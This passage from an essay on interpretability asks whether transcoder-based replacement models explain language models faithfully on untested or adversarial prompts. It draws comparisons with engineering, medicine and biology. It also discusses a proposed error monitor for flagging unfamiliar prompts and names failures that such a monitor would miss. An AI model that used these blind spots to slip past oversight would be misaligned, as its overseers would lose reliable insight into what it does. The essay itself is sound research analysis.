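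In general, though, the researchers found virtual weights hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Many of the largest weights for a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model connected it to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile) joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

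To filter out such connections, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. If a pair has a virtual weight of 0.1 and this average is 5, its TWERA is 0.5. A pair whose features are never active together has a TWERA of 0, even if its virtual weight is 2. The game feature's connections became much easier to interpret when sorted by TWERA.

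The correction makes the result depend on the sampled text again. Suppose that whenever the source in the second pair is active on ordinary text, other features keep the target below its threshold. On an unusual prompt, those other features might be inactive. If the source's activation is 3, it adds 6 to the target's preactivation and may activate the target. TWERA gives this connection a value of 0, although it could determine the output on an untested kind of prompt.

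TWERA also misses inhibition when one feature always keeps another inactive, because the two are never active together and their TWERA is therefore 0 too. Part of the mechanism that stops Haiku from saying "I can't answer" about Michael Jordan works this way. Ameisen and colleagues consider globally valid connections between interpretable units the ultimate goal of circuits research, and acknowledge that their attribution graphs are valid only locally. Even a perfect set of virtual weights would describe only the replacement model.

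### What a sample of prompts supports

The usual alternative is to test the explanation on prompts that played no part in producing it. If the explanation fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 prompts and a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so if all 300 pass, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts for their broad intervention tests. Even if all 20 had passed, we could be equally confident only that the failure rate was below about 14 percent.

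This reasoning is sound for prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it is useful for claims about ordinary use. It supports few conclusions about rare prompts. Suppose a model uses a different mechanism on one prompt in a million, perhaps when a particular phrase appears. A test of 3,000 random prompts would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including such a prompt, but a model that answers a billion prompts would use that mechanism about a thousand times.

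Adversarial prompts are a harder problem because attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who finds a phrase that triggers a failure can use it every time, so a failure rate of one in a million on ordinary text gives no protection. Searching for prompts on which the explanation fails is a better test than a larger random sample, although the strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on the searcher's skill.

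### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An early warning came from research on substitutes simpler than transcoders. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep, in the right order. They then simplified the second layer's attention head by keeping only the most important dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends.

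With just four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly all test sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original's predictions were still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with them. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did.

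Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements, but on brackets nested more than 10 deep it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time. A substitute can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

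Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplified models keep the features that vary most, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. Those features are enough for familiar sequences, but unfamiliar ones can depend on finer distinctions that the simplification discards. They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

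### Transcoders on new domains

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one transcoder for a single layer of GPT-2 Small and another for a single layer of Pythia-1.4B. They then tested both on three new kinds of text: web pages newer than the models' training data, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They call the last kind adversarial, although the prompts weren't designed to defeat a transcoder.

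Their main measure, normalized comprehensiveness, tests whether the features that seem important for a token really affect its logit. Let $\ell_0$ be the token's logit when the transcoder's output replaces the layer's, $\ell_{\setminus 32}$ the logit after removing the top 32 features, and $\ell_{\varnothing}$ the logit after removing all of them. The score is

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus 32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_{\varnothing}|}$$

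If these logits are 10, 7 and 6, the score is 3/4. The score can exceed 1 because the remaining features may lower the token's logit overall, so that removing only the top 32 reduces it more than removing all the features. A second measure, normalized AOPC, averages the same ratio over eight counts of removed features, from 1 to 128. The table gives the scores for unadjusted transcoders, along with scores on unused text from each transcoder's training corpus.

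| | Familiar text | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2, AOPC | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 0.735 |
| Pythia, comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia, AOPC | 0.664 | 0.839 | 0.725 | 0.899 |

On these two measures, the only drop from familiar text was GPT-2's on the adversarial prompts. Pythia scored higher on all three new kinds of text than on familiar text. These results do not fully support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations generally do not remain faithful on unfamiliar inputs.

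However, higher scores do not show that the transcoders work better on new text, because both measures start from the logit that the transcoder's output produces and so leave out whatever the transcoder missed. A third measure, the change in the model's prediction loss when the transcoder replaces the layer, includes what the transcoder missed. The loss change was largest on the adversarial prompts for both models, at 0.047 for GPT-2 and 0.035 for Pythia, compared with 0.020 to 0.030 on the other new texts. These changes are small, but each comes from replacing only one layer. A full replacement model replaces every MLP layer, so its errors can build up.

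The researchers explain the problem geometrically. For each kind of text, they found the 64 directions in which a layer's output was strongest and measured their distance from the main directions in the transcoder's dictionary, on a scale from 0 to about 11.3. For GPT-2, the distance was 5.9 on familiar text, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on the adversarial prompts. The model seems to use different directions on the new texts. But the filings and the adversarial prompts were almost equally distant, even though GPT-2's scores rose on one and fell on the other. This distance is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will hold.

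Their remedy adjusts the decoder vectors to the new text and leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features remain active. It takes a few seconds and about 2,000 unlabeled samples. For GPT-2 on the adversarial prompts, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.963 and reduced the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.001. Part of the gain may not be specific to unfamiliar text, since the adjustment also raised comprehensiveness on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109.

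The adjustment can also reverse an explanation. On a prompt that GPT-2 continues with "American," the researchers measured how strongly three features favored nationality words over unrelated words. With the original decoder the total was −0.55, so the features appeared to work against a nationality. With the adjusted decoder it was +1.39, although the features were equally active in both cases. In an attribution graph, such a change could turn an inhibiting edge into a promoting one. Because the method needs samples from the new domain, it can extend an explanation to financial filings once someone has collected some, but not to inputs that nobody anticipated.

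### Bounding the error

A proof that the error can never exceed some limit would cover inputs that nobody has sampled. Such a proof is difficult because errors can grow as they pass through the layers. The local replacement model avoids this growth by correcting each layer with an error measured on the prompt, but those corrections are unknown for an untested prompt.

Suppose the original model prefers one token to another by 2 logits, and express each layer's error by how much it could change that difference. The replacement model has ten layers. Each adds an error of at most 0.05 and multiplies the error it receives by at most $g$, called the gain. The largest possible error after layer $k$ is then

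$$E_k = g\,E_{k-1} + 0.05, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

With a gain of 1.0, the ten contributions simply add up to 0.5, and the replacement model must prefer the same token as the original. With a gain of 1.3, the total can reach

$$0.05 \times \frac{1.3^{10} - 1}{1.3 - 1} \approx 2.13$$

which is enough to overturn the two-logit margin. The layers are equally accurate in both cases. The first layer's error accounts for much of the difference, because it passes through nine more layers and grows from 0.05 to about 0.53.

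The error may never reach the bound of 2.13. If the ten errors were independent and equally likely to point in either direction, a typical total would be about 0.83 or less. The preferred token would then usually stay the same, but an attacker could look for an input on which the errors all point in the same direction.

To use this kind of bound on a language model, researchers would need the largest error and the largest gain over all the inputs in question. Measurements like those of Ameisen and colleagues are averages, but they show that discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original compound over layers after an intervention. Assuming a gain of 1 would therefore be unsafe.

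Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with far smaller networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Four was the longest list for which they could check every input, about 16.8 million in all. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of these inputs. The researchers found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

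These proofs assume that any part of the model the explanation does not cover takes the values that would hurt performance most. One proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 percent with about 4 million times less computation than checking every input. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation needed about 16 times less computation than that, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70 percent. The models' actual accuracy had not changed, so the guarantees were lower because of what the proofs had to assume about the unexplained parts.

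The worst losses came from small errors that combined. The matrix that determines attention in these models is a product of several others. A simple approximation of the product had only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, the error nodes of a large language model would be at least as hard to bound, since nobody knows how they combine either. Gross and colleagues suggest aiming for arguments about typical behavior instead, which might give useful limits but would not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

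### Conditions for a claim about untested inputs

A claim about generalization needs a stated domain. "Haiku adds by combining the last digits separately from the approximate size" could refer to 10,000 problems or to all arithmetic. Adding "on prompts of the form 'calc: a+b=', with both numbers from 0 to 99" narrows it to a claim someone can check.

Researchers should then measure the error across that domain, including its worst cases. An average error of 10 percent could mean 10 percent on every input, or 5 percent on most inputs and 55 percent on one in ten. If the high-error inputs have something in common, such as a rare language, the explanation may fail on that whole group, and the claim should exclude the group.

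The mechanism's predictions also need to hold under interventions on varied inputs from the domain. For addition, these could include problems with and without a carry, problems with small and large sums, and problems where both numbers end in the same digit. Barez and colleagues suggest treating a replacement model as a causal abstraction of the original, which means that changing a feature in the replacement should have the same effect as the corresponding change in the original. Researchers could also train replacement models to meet this standard. If the predicted effect appears for every kind of problem tested, it is reasonable to expect it on the untested problems in between, but much less reasonable to expect it on problems written out in words.

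The last requirement is a monitor that checks whether new inputs resemble the tested ones. It could measure the transcoders' error on every new prompt and flag any prompt whose error is higher than on, say, 99.9 percent of prompts in the domain. It should measure the highest error on any single token as well as the average, because a few large errors barely change the average. If five tokens in a thousand have an error of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2, the average is only 0.2035.

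Such a monitor would probably have flagged the disguised malware request, but one prompt cannot show how often it would catch such inputs. It would also miss failures that leave the error unchanged, such as a skipped step like the one in the Boolean network, or a change in why the model attends where it does. A low error is therefore a reason to keep relying on a mechanism that has already passed intervention tests, but it cannot replace those tests. When the monitor flags an input, the claim no longer applies to that input, and the model's operator needs another safeguard, such as human review.

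## How science and engineering draw conclusions from substitute models

Other fields also have to decide how far to trust a substitute in untested cases. Engineers simulate machines they have not built, and medical researchers use animals and laboratory measurements to predict patient outcomes. Only some of their methods have counterparts so far in work on replacement models.

### Calibrating a simulator against reality

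A simulator of a physical system usually contains quantities that nobody can measure directly. Calibration means choosing values for them that make the simulator fit real observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, allowed for the possibility that the simulator is wrong even with the best values. One of their cases was a release of radioactive material at Tomsk. In simplified form, they write each observation $z$ as

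$$z = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + e$$

where $x$ stands for the known conditions, $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ contains the unknown quantities and $e$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy function, $\delta(x)$, is the simulator's error under each set of conditions. Researchers don't know this function, so they assign probabilities to the forms it might take and update them using the observations.

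O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the method with a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work equals effort times a fixed efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so an effort of $x$ produces $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. If researchers ignore the discrepancy and fit the simulator to efforts between 0.1 and 4, they get these estimates:

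| Observations | Estimated efficiency | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

More data makes the researchers more certain of a wrong value. The true efficiency is about three times the stated uncertainty away from the estimate with 11 observations, and more than six times with 91.

Including a discrepancy function makes the stated uncertainty more realistic and gives good predictions within the observed range. But more data from that range improves neither the estimate of the efficiency nor the prediction for an effort of 6, because for any efficiency, some discrepancy function fits the data perfectly. For example, an effort of 2 produces 1.18 units of work. With an efficiency of 0.65, the model predicts 1.30 and a discrepancy of −0.12 makes up the difference. With an efficiency of 0.5, it predicts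 1.00 and the discrepancy is +0.18.

Under the usual assumptions, the discrepancy term returns to zero far from the data, so the prediction there comes from the simulator alone. With an efficiency of 0.565, the simulator predicts 11.3 units of work for an effort of 20, but the machine would produce 6.5.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered a machine's true efficiency only when they made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy between the model and the machine. From an understanding of friction, they assumed that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes increasingly negative as effort increases. To extrapolate, researchers also need to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the observed range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging."

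Newer methods still depend on such assumptions. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) predicted how mirrors used to make computer chips respond to temperatures far above those in their data, and their predictions were much better than those of existing methods. To separate the physical quantities from the discrepancy, they fixed the simulator's average error over chosen ranges of conditions. Unless they knew otherwise, they assumed this average would be zero if the physical quantities were set to their true values.

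For a transcoder, the MLP's output equals the transcoder's estimate plus an error. This equation looks similar and has the same ambiguity. But an error node contains a value measured on one prompt, whereas a discrepancy function covers every $x$. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gives a corrected prediction for new conditions, with a range of uncertainty, while an error node provides neither for a new prompt.

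The equivalent step for a transcoder would be to model its error as a function of the prompt, and researchers have only begun to do this. Engels and colleagues predicted the size of an autoencoder's error quite well from the original model's activation, but anyone who has that activation can measure the error directly. A more useful function would predict the error from something known in advance, such as the prompt's language or subject.

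It would also need an assumption about how the error changes away from the tested prompts. *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a physics tutorial, shows how to build in the assumption that a model is more reliable at small $x$ than at large $x$. It is unclear which property of a prompt should take the place of $x$. One candidate, Lim and colleagues' measure of distance from familiar text, poorly predicted whether explanations held.

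### Error bounds for reduced models

Engineers often have to solve nearly the same equation many times, for instance to find how a part deforms under different loads. To save work, they can build a reduced-order model: they solve the full equation for a few well-chosen cases and approximate every other solution as a mixture of those. Some reduced models come with a certified error bound, which is a proven upper limit on the error.

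To calculate the bound, engineers substitute the approximate solution into the full equation. The difference between the two sides is the residual, which they can compute without knowing the exact solution. For example, the equation $0.5u = 1$ has the exact solution 2. An approximate solution of 1.96 makes the left side 0.98, so the residual is 0.02. Dividing the residual by 0.5 gives the error, 0.04.

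With many unknowns, the equation becomes $Au = f$, where $A$ is a matrix. If $\hat{u}$ is the approximate solution, the residual is

$$r = f - A\hat{u} = A(u - \hat{u})$$

If $A$ multiplies the length of every vector by at least $\alpha$, then

$$\lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert \le \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ is called the stability constant. With a residual of 0.02 and a stability constant of 0.5, the error is at most 0.04.

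*Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation* (2018) applies this method to elasticity, the study of how solid bodies deform under load. For each new case, engineers need the size of the residual and a guaranteed lower bound on the stability constant. They do most of the computation for both in advance, so checking a new case is fast.

The bound can be far larger than the error. Suppose $A$ multiplies the first of two unknowns by 0.001 and the second by 1. If the residual of 0.02 is entirely in the second, the error is also 0.02. But the stability constant is 0.001, so the bound is 20. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) describes the usual bound as "extremely pessimistic" when the constant is small, which it says is common.

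Researchers could compute something close to a residual for a replacement model. At each layer, they would give the original MLP the input that the uncorrected replacement model produces, and compare its output with the transcoder's. Running every original MLP takes about as long as running the original model, so an error bound based on these differences would save no time on a single prompt. It would be useful only if it covered many prompts at once.

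The stability constant is the harder part. Its counterpart in a network is a limit on how much later layers can amplify an error, as in the ten-layer bound. If each layer of an 18-layer model could at worst triple an error, a residual of 0.02 in the first layer would give a bound of about 2.6 million, which is too large to be useful.

Parts of a transformer can amplify errors considerably. Normalization divides by the size of the residual stream, so it magnifies errors when the stream is small. In attention, if a query has length 20, moving a key by 0.1 in the query's direction raises the score by 2. If two positions were tied, this raises the attention weight of the position whose key moved from 0.5 to 0.88.

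Elastic bodies have a stability constant because a properly supported body resists every deformation to some extent. No comparable law limits how much a trained network amplifies a small change. Some amplification is also necessary, because adding "not" to a long prompt should sometimes reverse the answer. Researchers could train a network to amplify less, but the resulting certificate would apply to a different model.

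Engineers interested in a single output can estimate its error more tightly than the general bound allows. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) uses a second equation, the adjoint, to calculate how strongly that output depends on each part of the solution. A backward pass through a language model similarly calculates how sensitive a logit is to an error at each layer. Researchers could use these sensitivities to estimate the effect of a transcoder's errors, but the estimate would not be guaranteed, because the sensitivities may change as the errors grow.

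### Matching the evidence to the decision

Standards for medical devices base the amount of evidence a simulation needs on how its result will be used, rather than requiring proof that the simulation is accurate. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard usually known as V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), calls for evidence in proportion to how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

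Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance in an FDA webinar of the same name, divides the process into nine steps. The manufacturer first states a question about the real world, such as whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. Asking whether the device is safe would be too broad. The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. The next step is to plan what evidence to collect and justify why the expected results would be sufficient. After collecting the evidence, the manufacturer judges whether it is sufficient and writes a report.

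*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) considers two uses of one simulation of the metal plates that hold broken ribs together. In the first, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with new shapes. A wrong decision would be about equally harmful in both cases, but the first relied more on the simulation and therefore carried a higher model risk. For convenience, Park and Lee applied the checks required for the riskier use to both.

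The simulation agreed with physical bending tests to within 5 percent and predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2 percent. Park and Lee did not physically test the plates with extra holes, and they validated the simulation under only one test condition. They therefore limited their conclusions to titanium rib plates of the same family in this bending test.

No such standard exists for replacement models. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes standalone data-driven models, which would include transcoders. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a later FDA draft applies the same ideas to AI models used in drug development. But the draft covers using a model's output as evidence about a drug, not explaining how the model produced that output.

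A standard for attribution graphs could use the same two questions: how much a decision relies on the graph, and how much harm a mistake could do. An engineer looking for faulty training data behind a wrong answer may need only the graph. The engineer can inspect the data directly, so the decision hardly relies on the graph, and a mistake wastes an afternoon. A bank might use the same kind of graph as its only evidence that a model ignores race when assessing loans. Because that decision relies entirely on the graph and a mistake could harm thousands of people, the bank would need a measured detection rate and a second method.

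Šekrst and Geld make a similar proposal for explanations written by natural language autoencoders. For exploratory work, they think it may be enough to report an error rate and clearly separate tested from untested claims. In an audit, a claim about what an internal state does should pass an intervention check before it is recorded.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical trials sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, a result that researchers can observe sooner or more easily than the one patients care about. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their irregular heartbeats.

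The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Died from arrhythmia or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had improved the surrogate in all these patients, yet death was about 2.5 times as common among those who kept taking them. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

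A measurement can predict an outcome well until someone acts to change the measurement. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were at greater risk, but a drug could reduce the irregular heartbeats and also harm the heart in another way. Reconstruction error and the replacement score are surrogates for what researchers want, which is transcoders that compute as the original does. A change in training can improve either number without making the transcoder more faithful.

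This seems to have happened on a small scale. Ameisen and colleagues' larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but predicted the original model's response to perturbations slightly less well. The equivalent test would be to train many transcoders by different methods and check whether those with better scores also predict the results of interventions better. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, but nobody has established a score that can replace the interventions. If the real concern is behavior on untested inputs, the interventions are also only a surrogate.

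### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose researchers find that a chemical causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does so in humans. They need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But if they knew enough about humans to be sure of that, they might already know whether the chemical causes cancer in humans, and not need the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi argues that several methods economists use to apply experimental results to new populations have this problem.

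One proposed solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* recommends for research on animals. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If the chemical harms rats because a liver enzyme turns it into a substance that damages DNA, researchers can check whether human liver tissue produces that substance too, without tracing the whole process in humans. Khosrowi doubts that this will work in typical economic applications.

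Replacement models face the same circularity. To be sure that a transcoder works as the original does, we would have to know how the original works, which is what we wanted the transcoder to tell us. Interventions already let us compare the two models one stage at a time. When researchers suppress the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they test a single stage without needing to understand the rest of the network. The comparison can still miss a stage that the replacement model skips, as when the cross-layer transcoder skipped one in the Boolean network.

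### The model-organism analogy

Biologists study a few species, called model organisms, in great depth and apply much of what they learn from them to other species. Fruit flies and mice are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that biologists think of these organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how they represent other systems.

AI researchers use "model organism" in two other ways. Some use it for models with deliberately planted behaviors, like those in *AuditBench*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it for networks, such as GPT-2, that many groups agree to study so that they can check one another's results. Šekrst and Geld meant the biological sense when they compared replacement models to model organisms. In their view, inferences from both depend on a similarity that people often question but seldom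 test.

Levy and Currie explain in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that an inference from a model organism is an empirical extrapolation, often based on shared ancestry. Mice and humans, for example, inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, which is a reason to expect similarities even in parts that nobody has compared. A theoretical model, such as a set of equations for predators and prey, rests instead on explicit, known similarities to its target. Levy and Currie conclude that inferences of the kind drawn from model organisms are unique to biology.

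If they are right, the analogy makes replacement models look better supported than they are. A transcoder resembles the MLP it replaces because training made their outputs similar on a certain body of text, not because they share an ancestor. This gives much less reason than common ancestry would to expect similarity elsewhere. The replacement model copies the attention layers and embeddings directly from the original, so their similarity is certain, but the transcoders' similarity to the MLPs has to be tested.

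The matching step would be an independent reason to expect transcoders to find the original network's own units. *Sparse Transformer* made a start by recovering known units in small models, with partial success. To extend such results to a large language model, researchers would need evidence that the success rate holds as models grow and the text changes.

### Access to the original

In most of these fields, researchers use a substitute because they cannot experiment freely on the original. Nobody could repeat the Tomsk release under different conditions. In CAST, no patient could take both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months, so researchers had to compare two large groups. Interpretability researchers, however, can run the original network twice on the same prompt, changing one feature the second time. Apart from small numerical differences, any change in the output comes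 from the intervention.

Researchers can also copy the network, damage the copy and start again, and they can measure every internal value without the noise in O'Hagan's equation. Checking whether a score predicts the results of interventions takes computer time, whereas checking a medical surrogate can take years and put patients at risk. Presence claims are therefore easier to test than most claims about people or the climate, and researchers have less excuse for relying on a substitute's similarity to the network when they could test the substitute.

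Outside researchers, however, can send prompts to a company's private model but usually can't change its activations or train a transcoder on them. They have to rely on the company's experiments or on similar open models, so they again face the problem of extrapolating from one system to another.
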